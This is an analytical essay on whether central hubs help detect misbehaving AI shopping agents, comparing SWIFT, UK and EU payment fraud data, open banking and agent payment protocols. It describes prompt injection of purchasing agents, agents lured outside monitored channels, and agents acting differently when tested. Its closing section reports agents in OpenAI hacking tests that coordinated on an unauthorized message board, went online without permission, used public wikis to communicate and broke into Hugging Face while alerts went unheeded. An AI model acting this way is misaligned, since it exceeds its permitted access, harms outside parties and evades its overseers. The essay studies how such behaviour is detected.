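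Banks along the payment route raised the doubts, mostly for reasons that had little to do with theft. The New York Fed initially rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the next bank in the chain. The thieves added the missing details and resent them, and five went through automatically. At the end of that day, Fed staff asked Bangladesh Bank about 12 of the orders, partly because they paid individuals. It was almost 4 a.m. in Dhaka, and the malware was blocking incoming messages.

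On Friday the Fed reviewed all the orders by hand and noticed the word "Jupiter". The Philippine accounts were at a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer it was a "total fluke" that the Fed had not paid the full amount. The four Philippine payments that had already gone out also contained the word, but the review came too late to stop them.

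The $20 million was saved because the thieves had addressed it to a "fundation," and the misspelling led both Deutsche Bank, which was an intermediary, and a Sri Lankan bank to query the payment, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. Accounts differ on how much the mistake mattered elsewhere. Banking sources in Reuters' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* said that a typo and the unusual number of private payees had also alerted the Fed. In none of these accounts did SWIFT raise the alarm.

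Bangladesh Bank's staff discovered the orders on Saturday, when they finally got their SWIFT messages to print. They emailed New York at an address that nobody monitored on weekends, and by the time the Fed had alerted the other banks, the $81 million was moving into Philippine casinos. The legal aftermath has lasted more than ten years. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered $81 million confiscated from Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, which had held the accounts (Dhaka Tribune's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC*). Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against the same bank was still open in April 2026, when the judge ruled on which documents to seal (New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026). In November the report in the Bangladeshi criminal case missed its deadline for the hundredth time (bdnews24, 2026).

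The theft is good evidence that authenticating orders is not enough to detect fraud, but weaker evidence that a central monitor could not have caught the thieves. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank sent the Fed 285 payment orders, none of them to an individual. The thieves sent about a month's worth in four hours, mostly to individuals. A program that compared new orders with old ones could have held them for review, as credit card companies already did with unusual purchases. The Fed usually checked for suspicious patterns a day later, and Fortune (2016) reports that the Fed's reviews focused mainly on money laundering and sanctions.

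Real-time checks could have delayed legitimate payments. Shehriyar Antia, who had worked in the Fed unit that handled these accounts, told Reuters that it had to balance stopping obvious fraud against letting customers make new payments promptly. The operator of an agent hub would face the same choice with less evidence of what is normal. Bangladesh Bank had a long and very regular payment history, whereas a company may start using a purchasing agent specifically to find new suppliers.

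### SWIFT's Customer Security Programme

Reuters (2016) reported that Bangladesh Bank officials thought SWIFT and the New York Fed shared the blame. SWIFT denied responsibility for how the bank had installed and run its connection. A police investigator told Das and Spicer that the bank had no firewall and linked the computers on its SWIFT system with secondhand $10 switches. SWIFT could not see any of that from the messages it carried.

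SWIFT responded in 2016 with the Customer Security Programme, which sets security rules for the computers that banks use to connect to the network. SWIFT's chief executive at the time, Gottfried Leibbrandt, said each customer was still "responsible for the security of its own environment" (FF News). The program gives SWIFT some influence over systems it does not run.

Each year a bank compares its systems with Swift's list of controls, fixes any gaps and has an independent assessor check the result. The 2026 list has 26 mandatory controls and six advisory ones, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. The assessor can come from another department of the same bank. The bank then declares how far it complies, and Swift's *Customer Security Programme* explains that supervisors can see the results, as can other banks that have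 been given access. Swift can report a non-compliant bank to its supervisor, and it selects some banks each year for an outside assessment.

By the 2021 deadline, 89 percent of SWIFT's customers had declared that they complied, and they accounted for more than 99 percent of its traffic (Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022)). The remaining 11 percent amounted to more than 1,000 institutions. Their small share of traffic may understate the risk they pose, because thieves can use the login of a small bank with weak security to send very large orders.

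The declarations are also weak evidence of how secure the banks are for the rest of the year. Deloitte carried out more than 200 assessments in 2025 and found that 80 percent of large institutions failed at first and 10 percent still failed after making fixes. Deloitte sells these assessments, so it has a reason to stress how hard they are to pass. But if its figures are roughly right, many banks fall short of the rules until an assessor checks them.

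There is less evidence about actual attacks, and it comes mainly from SWIFT. FF News' *SWIFT report gives new insights into cyber threats* summarizes SWIFT's 2019 report on 15 months of investigations. In most cases, SWIFT and the banks identified the target before the attackers could create a fraudulent message, which SWIFT credits mainly to banks sharing warnings about attackers' methods. This is encouraging, but the report covers only cases SWIFT investigated and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many thefts the program prevented. Disruption Banking says attacks on SWIFT users continued at a similar rate in 2019 and 2020, though fewer may have succeeded.

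The thieves had also cut individual fraudulent orders from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million, and had begun sending them during business hours to blend in with ordinary payments. But the vast majority of the fraudulent orders went between pairs of banks that had not dealt with each other in the previous two years. An operator is well placed to notice this, though honest new business relationships look the same at the start.

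An agent hub could copy SWIFT's program by setting security standards for participants and checking that they comply. This would be harder with agents than with banks. Most of SWIFT's members can afford an annual assessment, but the dental clinic can't, and its agent may behave differently after a software update the following week. Tests would have to be cheap, automatic and frequent, and even then the agent might behave differently when it isn't being tested.

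### When the right person approves the wrong payment

Better security at Bangladesh Bank might have kept the thieves from getting a login. Security of that kind would not help when a criminal persuades the rightful user to send the money, which British banks call authorized push payment (APP) fraud. The account holder logs in on the usual phone and confirms the payment, so the bank's identity checks all correctly identify the user.

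According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, British customers lost £576.4 million to authorized push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, up 19 percent from 2024. There were 248,070 cases, and victims got back £354.3 million, or 61 percent. Losses from unauthorized fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million. Banks stopped about 70 percent of attempted unauthorized fraud by value.

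The total combines two opposite trends. In some APP frauds, the customer means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but a criminal substitutes a different account number. Banks can often catch this by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. These redirection scams have fallen from more than half of APP losses in 2020 to less than a quarter.

In the other group, the money reaches the person the customer meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster. For example, the investment does not exist, or the seller never ships the goods. These losses rose 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million. A name check does not catch these scams because the name is correct, and customers who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Many of these scams also start with small payments that look normal. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case.

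Criminals may have moved from frauds that banks can check to frauds they can't, but the figures do not prove it. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank confirms it, and victims of investment scams can take years to realize what happened, so some of the 2025 increase reflects older crimes.

A hub can catch only some of the fraud that hijacked agents commit. Suppose someone plants instructions in an email that the clinic's purchasing agent reads. If the instructions tell the agent to send the supplier's money to a new account, a hub can compare that account with the one the supplier registered and refuse the payment. If they tell it to buy from a dishonest but registered seller, the operator sees an order for one sterilizer at $5,800, signed with the agent's own key. The clinic's mandate allows the agent to buy a sterilizer for up to $6,000. Nothing in the order reveals the fraud, which comes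 to light only when no sterilizer arrives.

A tighter mandate would limit the damage. If the clinic named three approved suppliers, the order would fail, but the clinic would also lose much of the benefit of having an agent search the market. British open banking has a similar weakness despite its licensed firms and limited permissions. Open Banking (2026) reports that banks there say social engineering, in which criminals manipulate customers, is still the main driver of fraud.

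Hijacked agents differ from deceived bank customers in some ways that could make them easier to catch in a hub. A hub's operator might be able to read the text that misled an agent, provided the agent read it inside the hub, whereas a bank usually can't hear the phone call in which a criminal coaches a customer. An attack that works on one copy of an agent may also work on thousands of others, while a human scammer has to persuade each victim. The potential losses are therefore larger, but such an attack could also produce a burst of similar orders that an operator would notice.

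Agent misbehavior is also harder to catch than fraud against people. A defrauded person usually finds out eventually and complains to the bank, which is how UK Finance can count the cases. But if a hijacked agent pays 8 percent too much for a real sterilizer, the clinic may never know. The operator would then have no complaint to investigate and no confirmed case to train its monitor on.

Much of the evidence of APP fraud also lies outside the banks. Among cases where victims reported how the fraud began, 66 percent started online and 17 percent by phone or text message. UK Finance represents banks and wants technology companies to share the cost of fraud, so it has an interest in stressing these figures. Still, it describes a supporting trial in which a major online platform's detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30 percent when UK Finance shared intelligence with it.

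Since October 2024, British rules have made the sending and receiving banks share the cost of refunding most victims of domestic APP fraud. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an independent report for the payments regulator found that the policies reduced losses in their first year. UK Finance says reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud." Both could be right, because UK Finance's rising total includes international transfers and larger payments that the rules do not cover.

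### Agents that leave the hub

An operator has even less information when an agent acts outside the hub. Reid and colleagues describe substrate escape, in which someone induces an agent to continue on channels its owner does not control.

An agent can end up dealing outside the hub because it can gain new connections while it works. An ordinary program connects only to the services its developers chose. A general-purpose agent that can browse or install tools may accept a new connection because it seems useful for the task. The owner may still believe that the hub's rules protect the agent when it is dealing with strangers on the open web. The hub's log might show only a negotiation that stopped early, which also happens when a buyer loses interest.

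The agent's owner would have to apply all the controls that Reid and colleagues suggest. The owner can limit the agent to an approved list of tools and connections, design it to treat a link from a counterparty as information rather than an instruction, and hire testers to try to lure it out of the hub before it goes into use. The hub's operator can require these precautions for entry, much as SWIFT does with its controls, but has to rely on each participant to keep them in place.

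People already fall for a similar trick in purchase scams, where they pay in advance for something that never arrives. UK Finance explains that many online platforms offer secure payment, but criminals persuade buyers to use a bank transfer instead. The platform may have verified its sellers and offered refunds, but its protections end when the buyer pays elsewhere. Purchase scams made up 71 percent of British authorised push payment fraud cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671. UK Finance does not say how many of these victims had turned down a safer way to pay.

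Agents can also misbehave outside a hub without anyone luring them there. Two sellers might trade honestly in a marketplace but fix their prices by email. A company might run one well-behaved agent in the hub and a careless one on the open web. No marketplace log would have recorded the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it was not a transaction.

### How much coverage a hub needs

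Simple arithmetic shows when these gaps outweigh the benefit of a hub. Let *c* be the hub's coverage, *h* the detection rate inside it and *o* the rate outside. The overall detection rate is then

*c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *o*

Let *b* be the detection rate if there were no hub. The hub improves detection only if the overall rate is higher than *b*. As long as *h* is greater than *o*, rearranging gives

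*c* > (*b* − *o*) / (*h* − *o*)

Suppose monitors would catch 40 percent of misbehavior without a hub, but with one they catch 60 percent inside it and 10 percent outside. The hub then increases the share caught only if more than 60 percent of misbehavior passes through it, since (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.6. If 900 of every 1,000 bad acts pass through the hub, the monitors catch 540 inside and 10 outside, or 55 percent overall. If only 500 do, they catch 300 inside and 50 outside, or 35 percent, which is less than the 40 percent they would catch without a hub.

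These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that a hub worsens detection outside it. If detection outside stayed at 40 percent, any amount of coverage would help. There are reasons to expect some decline. Companies might stop watching their own agents because they assume the operator is doing it. Websites and security firms might spend less on monitoring an open web that most honest agents have left. The misbehavior that stays outside would also tend to be the best hidden. But nobody has measured the size of this effect, and a fall from 40 to 10 percent is a pessimistic guess. If the rate fell only to 30 percent, the hub would need coverage of just over 33 percent.

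Sceptics argue more convincingly that a hub's share of transactions can overstate its share of misbehavior. An operator can easily report the first, but the formula uses the second. If 900,000 of a million daily purchases go through the hub, and one in 1,000 is bad inside it and nine in 1,000 are bad outside it, there are 900 bad purchases on each side. The hub then handles 90 percent of purchases but covers only 50 percent of the misbehavior. With that coverage, the hub in the example above would make detection worse.

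Better monitoring can also reduce coverage by driving dishonest agents out of the hub. Suppose the operator raises its detection rate from 60 to 80 percent, and enough dishonest agents leave that coverage drops from 90 to 60 percent. If 10 percent of misbehavior outside the hub is caught, overall detection falls from 55 to 52 percent. Criminals change their methods when a check starts to work. Card thieves, for example, learned to trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes.

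Supporters of hubs can answer that some would-be offenders will give up instead of moving. The formula leaves this out because it measures the share of misbehavior that monitors catch, not the amount that gets through. Without a hub, 600 of 1,000 bad acts would go undetected. If a hub with 50 percent coverage deterred 200 of them, 520 of the remaining 800 would go undetected. The detection rate would fall from 40 to 35 percent even though there would be less harm. The formula also counts a $5 fraud the same as a $5 million fraud, but this can be corrected by counting money lost instead of acts.

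By this calculation, hub operators have a reason to care about the open web. At 50 percent coverage, raising detection inside the hub from 60 to 80 percent brings the overall rate to 45 percent, and so does raising detection outside from 10 to 30 percent. The outside improvement might be easier to achieve, through shared identity standards, because outside monitoring starts from such a low level.

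### Controlling what agents need

Supporters of hubs also reply that other businesses can require agents to use one. An agent can negotiate anywhere, but a seller eventually wants to be paid. If banks and card networks accept payments only from agents that a hub has admitted, most commercial agents will have to use one. US banks have already started turning away agents that use a customer's login. Online stores and delivery companies could make similar demands.

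This would probably work well against fraud that depends on a large payment. If a seller moves the clinic's agent to a private channel but still needs a $6,000 payment to go through the hub, the operator can compare that payment with the mandate. UK Finance wants the government to do something similar for human shoppers by requiring online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment.

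Controlling payments does less to help the operator detect misbehavior. Every APP fraud passes through a bank, so banks have complete coverage of these payments, yet customers still lost £576.4 million in 2025. If agents bargain elsewhere, the hub's operator sees the amount and the payee but not the conversation that would explain them. A hub that carries only payments may therefore have high coverage and a low detection rate. To raise detection as well, it would have to require agents to negotiate inside the hub, but an operator can't easily tell whether a complete order was negotiated somewhere else.

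Some misbehavior involves no payment, such as leaking the clinic's patient records, posting fake reviews or passing planted instructions to other agents. Sellers that keep prices high by watching one another do get paid, but through ordinary sales. Blocking payments to unregistered agents would not expose any of this.

Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency, or trade services such as computing time directly with one another. The simplest way around the rule is for an agent to act as its user. If it operates the clinic manager's browser and pays with the manager's card, the bank may take it for an ordinary customer. To prevent this, banks would have to tell agents from people reliably, and mistaking a person for an agent would mean refusing a real customer's payment.

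## Do common formats and logins make misbehavior visible?

Banks had trouble telling software from people before AI agents existed. Budgeting apps that log in with customers' bank passwords, a practice called screen scraping, look to the bank like the customers. Europe dealt with this mainly by making the companies behind these apps identify themselves, without sending their traffic through a hub. Supporters of open networks can therefore argue that standardization provides much of what people credit to hubs, without confining agents.

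### From shared passwords to certificates

Screen scraping spread because it needed no help from the banks. *Screen Scraping in Australian Finance* (Jevglevskaja and Buckley, 2023) reports that perhaps 5,000 Australians used it in 2001, and that more than two million were giving out their login details by 2017. The paper also cites an industry estimate of 65 to 85 million American users in 2020.

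Jevglevskaja and Buckley divide screen scraping into three parts: the customer hands over a password, software copies data from the bank's web pages, and the software impersonates the customer. The impersonation hides misbehavior the most. A budgeting app and a thief with a stolen password may both log in from an unfamiliar server and download a year of transactions, so a bank that tries to block the thief risks blocking the app too.

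The European Banking Authority (EBA) wanted to end screen scraping altogether. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the EBA as saying that outside companies would "no longer be able to screen scrape" under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). But the European Commission had the final say and, after companies objected, it kept a modified version. A licensed company may still use the customer's login and copy data from the page, provided it shows the bank a certificate that identifies it. For payment accounts, the EU and Britain banned scraping by companies that don't identify themselves to the bank. Jevglevskaja and Buckley therefore call it a myth that the EU and Britain banned screen scraping.

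Under the technical rules' chapter titled *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, a bank can either build a dedicated interface for outside companies or let them identify themselves on the website its customers use. If a dedicated interface fails, the companies can normally fall back on the customer website, but they must still identify themselves, log the data they access and justify using the website if a regulator asks. Every session also needs a unique identifier, a detailed log and timestamps from a synchronized clock. An investigator can then match the bank's record of a session with the company's, even though no central operator holds either record.

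These rules help with attribution, but they don't let the bank see what the customer asked the company making the payment request to do. The bank can see who is asking and where the money is going. The company has to provide only the information the customer would have given, and the rules count extra checks on the customer's consent as obstacles that a dedicated interface must not create.

An AI agent that works through a person's browser brings back the old problem because it uses the customer's session and can do anything the customer can do there, such as changing a delivery address. A dedicated bank interface, by contrast, permits only a few actions. Under a compromise like Europe's, a store could let such agents use its ordinary website if they identified themselves.

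That would be harder to achieve in shopping than in banking. European companies had a legal right of access, so they lost little by identifying themselves, and they could lose their licenses if they misbehaved. American shopping agents have no such right, so their makers have more reason not to identify them.

### Britain's single standard and Europe's many

Britain and the EU both started from the PSD2 directive, which prescribed no particular technology, but Britain standardized more. A 2017 British competition order set up a body to write one standard for the largest banks, covering interfaces, data formats, security and customer redress. In the EU, groups of banks wrote their own standards, including the Berlin Group's NextGenPSD2, STET in France and PolishAPI in Poland. A company that wanted customers across Europe had to support several of these standards, along with each bank's own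 way of applying them.

The evidence on reliability favors Britain's approach but is thin. Jevglevskaja and Buckley quote TrueLayer, a company that connects apps to banks, as saying in 2022 that the fallback route "remains heavily used in some EU markets" because the banks' interfaces still did not work well. TrueLayer has an interest in pressing banks to improve, but the European Commission seems to have seen a problem too. In June 2023 it proposed requiring every bank to run a dedicated interface that meets minimum standards of availability and performance.

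A dedicated interface can withhold any data that an outside company's service doesn't require. On the customer website, which is the fallback, the bank relies on the company not to take that data. If an unreliable standard leads companies to use the fallback heavily, the bank may therefore be able to identify them but have little control over what they take.

The number of standards may not be the main reason for the difference, because Britain also had a body dedicated to making its standard work and only one national market to cover. Banks under both systems have to publish quarterly figures on how well their interfaces perform, which would allow a better comparison if they all measured failures the same way.

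Neither system covers everything. The rules apply to payment accounts, so an app that wants to see a customer's savings or mortgage may still need to scrape the bank's website. That information can be the most useful to lenders. A standard for agents could leave a similar gap if it covered payments but not the bargaining that led to them.

Fraud statistics do not settle which approach is better either. British banks sort their figures by type of scam, while EU regulators sort theirs by payment type and how the customer logged in. A difference between the totals would also reflect different payment habits and refund rules. The EU's figures are more useful for judging whether a stronger login reduces fraud.

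### Fraud with and without strong authentication

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, which means the customer must provide two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. For online payments, the resulting authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer approved. If malware then changes the payee, the code no longer matches.

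The newest Europe-wide figures come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB). It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud rose 17 percent in a year to €4.2 billion in 2024, but that was only about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments.

| Payment type | Fraud in 2024 | Share of value paid | Average fraudulent payment |
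|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | €2,155 |
| Card payments | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | €76 |
| Cash withdrawals | about €135 million | 0.010% | €363 |
| Direct debits | €112 million | 0.001% | €1,516 |
| E-money | about €102 million | 0.018% | €105 |

(The amounts for cash withdrawals and e-money come from multiplying the number of frauds by their average size.)

Fraud rates for card payments fit the case for stronger logins. Within the EEA, the fraud rate was twice as high for card payments without strong authentication as for those with it. When the seller's payment provider was outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value. But for credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication.

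Comparing fraud rates for credit transfers with and without strong authentication is a poor measure of whether the login causes or prevents fraud, because the two groups contain very different payments. Banks can skip strong authentication for transfers that thieves have little chance of exploiting, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. The fraud rate for the corporate transfers was around 0.0001 percent, a tenth of the average.

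The same caution applies to cards, even though card payments with strong authentication had less fraud, as expected. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters target payments that are likely to be exempt. If so, part of the gap comes from fraud moving to exempt payments, and requiring strong authentication everywhere would reduce total fraud by less than the gap implies. Card fraud was also 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, according to the EBA (2025). But fraud rates there were much higher even for payments with strong authentication, so weaker logins cannot fully explain the difference.

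A somewhat better test comes from an exemption that lets banks skip strong authentication for online card payments their software rates as low-risk. Payments exempted this way had a fraud rate of 0.08 to 0.09 percent in 2024, about the same as the 0.091 percent for all remote card payments. Payments chosen for their safety should have had a lower rate. Either the software was not good at finding safe payments, or skipping the check added about as much fraud as the software's selection avoided.

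The figures also don't allow a before-and-after comparison, because they have full coverage only from 2022 and the requirement came in around 2020. Banks could measure the effect properly by applying strong authentication to a random half of the payments they might have exempted. The existing figures make it likely that strong authentication reduces card fraud, but they don't show by how much.

### Whether fraud moved to tricking the payer

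Strong authentication offers little protection against authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal talks the customer into paying. Between 2023 and 2024, such manipulation rose from 65 to 74 percent of fraudulent credit transfers by value, and from 55 to 71 percent by number. It made up less than a tenth of the value of card fraud, where criminals can often use stolen details without involving the victim.

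Most of the growth in fraud by manipulation was additional fraud, not criminals switching from one method to the other. Fraudulent transfers rose from about €2 billion to €2.5 billion. Multiplying these totals by the shares gives an increase of roughly €540 million in fraud by manipulation, while all other transfer fraud fell by only about €60 million. Some criminals may have taken up manipulation because stealing logins had become harder, but three years of data aren't enough to separate that effect from the spread of cheaper and more convincing scams.

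The problem does not appear to have gone away since then. Irish payment fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

Agents could follow the same path. If every agent had to sign its requests with a hard-to-steal key, attackers would have more reason to plant instructions in the text agents read. Customers in the EEA bear about 85 percent of losses from credit-transfer fraud, compared with 38 percent for cards, and the EBA attributes this mainly to scams in which customers approved the payment themselves. An agent's signature might similarly leave its principal with the loss.

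### Checking the payee's name

A payee-name check uses a common format to help catch fraud without a central monitor watching all the payments. The payer enters a name and account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank, in a format both understand, whether the name matches the account. The answer is usually a match, a near match or no match.

Britain's largest banks introduced these checks in 2020. Total fraud losses don't measure how well the checks worked, because the total includes scams they don't catch, such as fake investments. A better test would count only losses from scams that redirect a payment to the wrong account, and compare banks that adopted the checks early with banks that adopted them late.

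Most banks in the euro area have had to offer the checks since October 9, 2025, so the European fraud figures for 2024 are too old to show any effect. Preliminary data from Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), cover the first full half-year afterward. Fraud in the first half of 2026 came to €50.8 million, 27 percent less than in the previous six months but 12 percent more than a year earlier. The total includes card and other payments that the checks don't affect, so it can't show whether the checks worked.

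Name checks might work better for agents than for people. A person in a hurry can dismiss a warning, whereas the dental clinic could set its software to stop any payment when the name does not match. But honest businesses often trade under one name and bank under another, so an agent that stopped at every mismatch would hold up many good payments. An agent that kept trying different names until it found a match would defeat the check.

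### ISO 20022 and structured payment messages

ISO 20022 is an international standard for the contents of payment messages. In SWIFT's older format, a bank could put a customer's name and address into a few lines of free text, and the receiving bank's software had to infer which word was a street and which was a city. ISO 20022 has a labeled field for each. It also has fields for the purpose of the payment and for anyone the payer or payee is acting for. SWIFT let banks use either format for cross-border payment instructions from March 2023 until November 22, 2025.

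The labels should help most with false alarms, such as the "Jupiter" match in the Bangladesh Bank theft. With ISO 20022, the word would be in the street field, so a filter checking for sanctioned ships could ignore it.

In that case, however, the better filter would have removed one of the false alarms that exposed the theft. A bank shouldn't depend on such luck, but when it cuts its false alarms, its staff also look at fewer payments, so it needs other checks to replace the accidental ones.

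Predictions that ISO 20022 will improve screening are easier to find than published measurements of its effect. A bank could measure this by running the same payments through the same filter in both formats and counting the false alarms and missed cases. The result would depend on how carefully senders filled in the fields, because copying an old free-text address into the new message gives the filter no additional information.

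An agent marketplace could use similar fields for the product, price, delivery date and spending limit, which would let software compare thousands of orders. But these fields would not naturally capture a false claim made during bargaining, such as that another buyer is waiting, and restricting agents to forms would make them much less useful.

### How a signed mandate records what the user authorized

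Several new protocols are meant to record what a person allowed an agent to buy, which bank messages leave out. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed documents called mandates. AP2 is open, so a buyer and a seller can use it without joining the same marketplace.

Suppose the manager of the dental clinic is at her desk when its agent finds a $5,800 sterilizer. The supplier signs the proposed order, which commits it to deliver on those terms. The manager sees the order on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen meant to obtain her informed consent. When she approves it, her device signs a Checkout Mandate that lists the goods, which the supplier keeps as evidence in case of a dispute. A separate Payment Mandate can go to the payment network and the card issuer, along with a signal that an agent took part.

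If the manager wants the agent to buy while she is away, it must first state its interpretation of her request. She confirms the interpretation with a fingerprint or similar proof and signs an "open" mandate with conditions, such as a particular type of sterilizer for no more than $6,000. Once the agent finds an order that meets the conditions, it closes the mandate and buys. A supplier that is unsure whether its product fits can insist that she come back and confirm.

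Software can reject an order that exceeds the limit, as with Hyundai Card's mandate at Kinexys. If the clinic later denied approving the purchase, the supplier could produce the signature. AP2 gives payment networks evidence for deciding who bears a loss, but the networks make that decision.

The record is less useful when the agent misunderstood the request. The manager may have asked for a sterilizer that fits on the counter, and the agent may have left the size out of the conditions. She could catch the omission on the confirmation screen, but people often approve such screens without reading them closely. AP2 aims to keep users' conversations with their agents private, so an investigator might see only the mandate. The order would meet every condition listed there, and the investigator would need the agent provider's records to discover that the manager had also specified a size.

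Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable thought a well-defined mandate would answer many questions about liability but doubted that consumers would understand what they were signing, especially after a long, open-ended conversation. Companies might respond by offering standard, preset instructions, which would be easier to check but would limit what the agent could do.

European card data suggest that approving payments in advance may increase the risk of fraud, though this is only a loose comparison. A customer can authorize a merchant once, with strong authentication, to take later payments without it. In 2024, these merchant-initiated payments had a fraud rate of 0.12 to 0.15 percent, compared with 0.091 percent for all remote card payments. They may be riskier for other reasons, such as the kinds of businesses that use them. They also lack AP2's detailed conditions, which might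 prevent some of the fraud.

### Whether too many protocols defeat the aim

The Clifford Chance roundtable counted four major standards that had appeared within a year: AP2, x402, ACP and MPP. The card networks also have their own schemes. AP2's designers warn that a patchwork of closed systems would prevent the payments industry from collecting common fraud signals across all agent transactions.

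The protocols do different jobs, however. With x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent resends the request with a payment attached, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The clinic's agent might pay two cents this way to look up a product's safety record. The payment shows that one digital wallet paid another, but it doesn't by itself show whose agent paid or whether anyone approved the purchase.

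The card networks' schemes are designed to recognize the agent and control its use of a card. A network can replace the card number with a token that only one agent can use, and the issuer can apply its usual fraud checks. Of these arrangements, the card schemes are the closest to a hub, because payments still go through a company that sees a large share of the traffic and can refuse them.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that the protocols form a stack and that probably no single one will win. Roundtable participants heard about a demonstration that supports this view, in which an agent used AP2 to find a service and x402 to start the payment. It is too early to say which combinations will last. Participants reported that x402 had handled more than 150 million transactions but that volumes had since dropped sharply, and they wondered whether incentives had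 inflated early demand. Companies are still investing in x402. The payments company Block, for example, joined the x402 Foundation in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

Having several protocols does little harm if their records can be joined. Suppose the clinic gives its agent a total budget of $6,000, and the agent spends $4,000 by card and $3,000 through x402. If both payments carried the same mandate number, the clinic's software could add them up and find that they exceed the budget. Without a shared number, each payment would look acceptable in its own system's records. Some roundtable participants expected agents to switch between banks, blockchains and other payment systems in real time, which would make such splits more common.

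Europe's experience with open banking suggests that identification is the part that most needs to be common. Banks there used different interfaces but accepted the same kinds of certificate, so a company could identify itself the same way to all of them. Agent protocols could differ in how they move money but agree on how to identify an agent, its principal and its mandate. That would preserve most of the benefit for attribution. It would not by itself reveal a seller that cheated a different clinic through each protocol, because someone would still have to combine the clinics' records.

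Too many standards can also create unplanned hubs. Jevglevskaja and Buckley explain that most financial apps that use screen scraping rely on a few specialist companies, such as Plaid and Yodlee, to collect data from banks and pass it on. If stores and agent makers find it too expensive to support every payment protocol, they may turn to similar intermediaries. Those companies would see a great deal of traffic, possibly without the duties that a regulator would impose on an official hub.

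People can use the same format and still mean different things by it. The European fraud statistics use common definitions, yet payment companies put 38 percent of the value of in-person card fraud into a category for "other" fraudulent orders. They also reported 26 percent of remote card payments without strong authentication as outside the scope of the requirement, a share the EBA and ECB consider high enough to investigate. A court ruling on what counts as e-money may force some countries to revise their past figures. The EBA and ECB also qualify the word "authorized," because proof that a customer authenticated a payment does not prove that the customer authorized it.

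Agent mandates could have the same problem. One company might mark an order "approved by user" when a person has looked at the final price, while another might do so when a person set the conditions a month earlier. A $6,000 limit might or might not include tax and shipping. Both companies' records would pass a format check, but a monitor trained on one company's data would misread the other's. To prevent this, standards bodies could publish difficult test cases and require companies to show that they record them the same way.

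## Who notices misbehavior, and who is told?

Common formats can make alerts more accurate, but someone still has to understand an alert, act on it and tell the people it concerns. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are the closest direct evidence of how well people do this with AI agents. In one, agents in a restricted research environment coordinated with one another and later broke into Hugging Face. In the other, agents with web access used public wikis as message boards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers believe the two groups of agents were separate.

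### The alert that did not stop the test

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking tests of hacking skill, which OpenAI ran without some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents online without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
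| June 27 | An automated alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call security staff | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert after a shared software repository failed | Incident responders | Took the repository offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | A break-in at Hugging Face on July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which announced it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
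| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link, and the public on July 21 |

On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, the monitoring tool flagged real misbehavior. Staff traced the activity to the right test and found the message board. OpenAI does not explain why staff let the test continue. One likely reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. A marketplace's staff could dismiss deceptive bargaining in the same way.

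Knowledge of the problem was also scattered. One team saw the message board in May and the on-call staff found it again in June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. OpenAI had the kind of central view that supporters of hubs want, but for weeks it did not link what its staff had found.

OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have." No outside review has determined whether they should have. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, but looked mostly at July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so the account of the June decision comes from OpenAI.

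OpenAI says its current monitoring software, which reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already had such monitors in May but did not run them on these tests. The claim is plausible, because some agents wrote openly that they were attacking another company. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on the next one. It also gives no false alarm rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, reveals less in its written reasoning. A hub's operator would usually have no access to agents' written reasoning.

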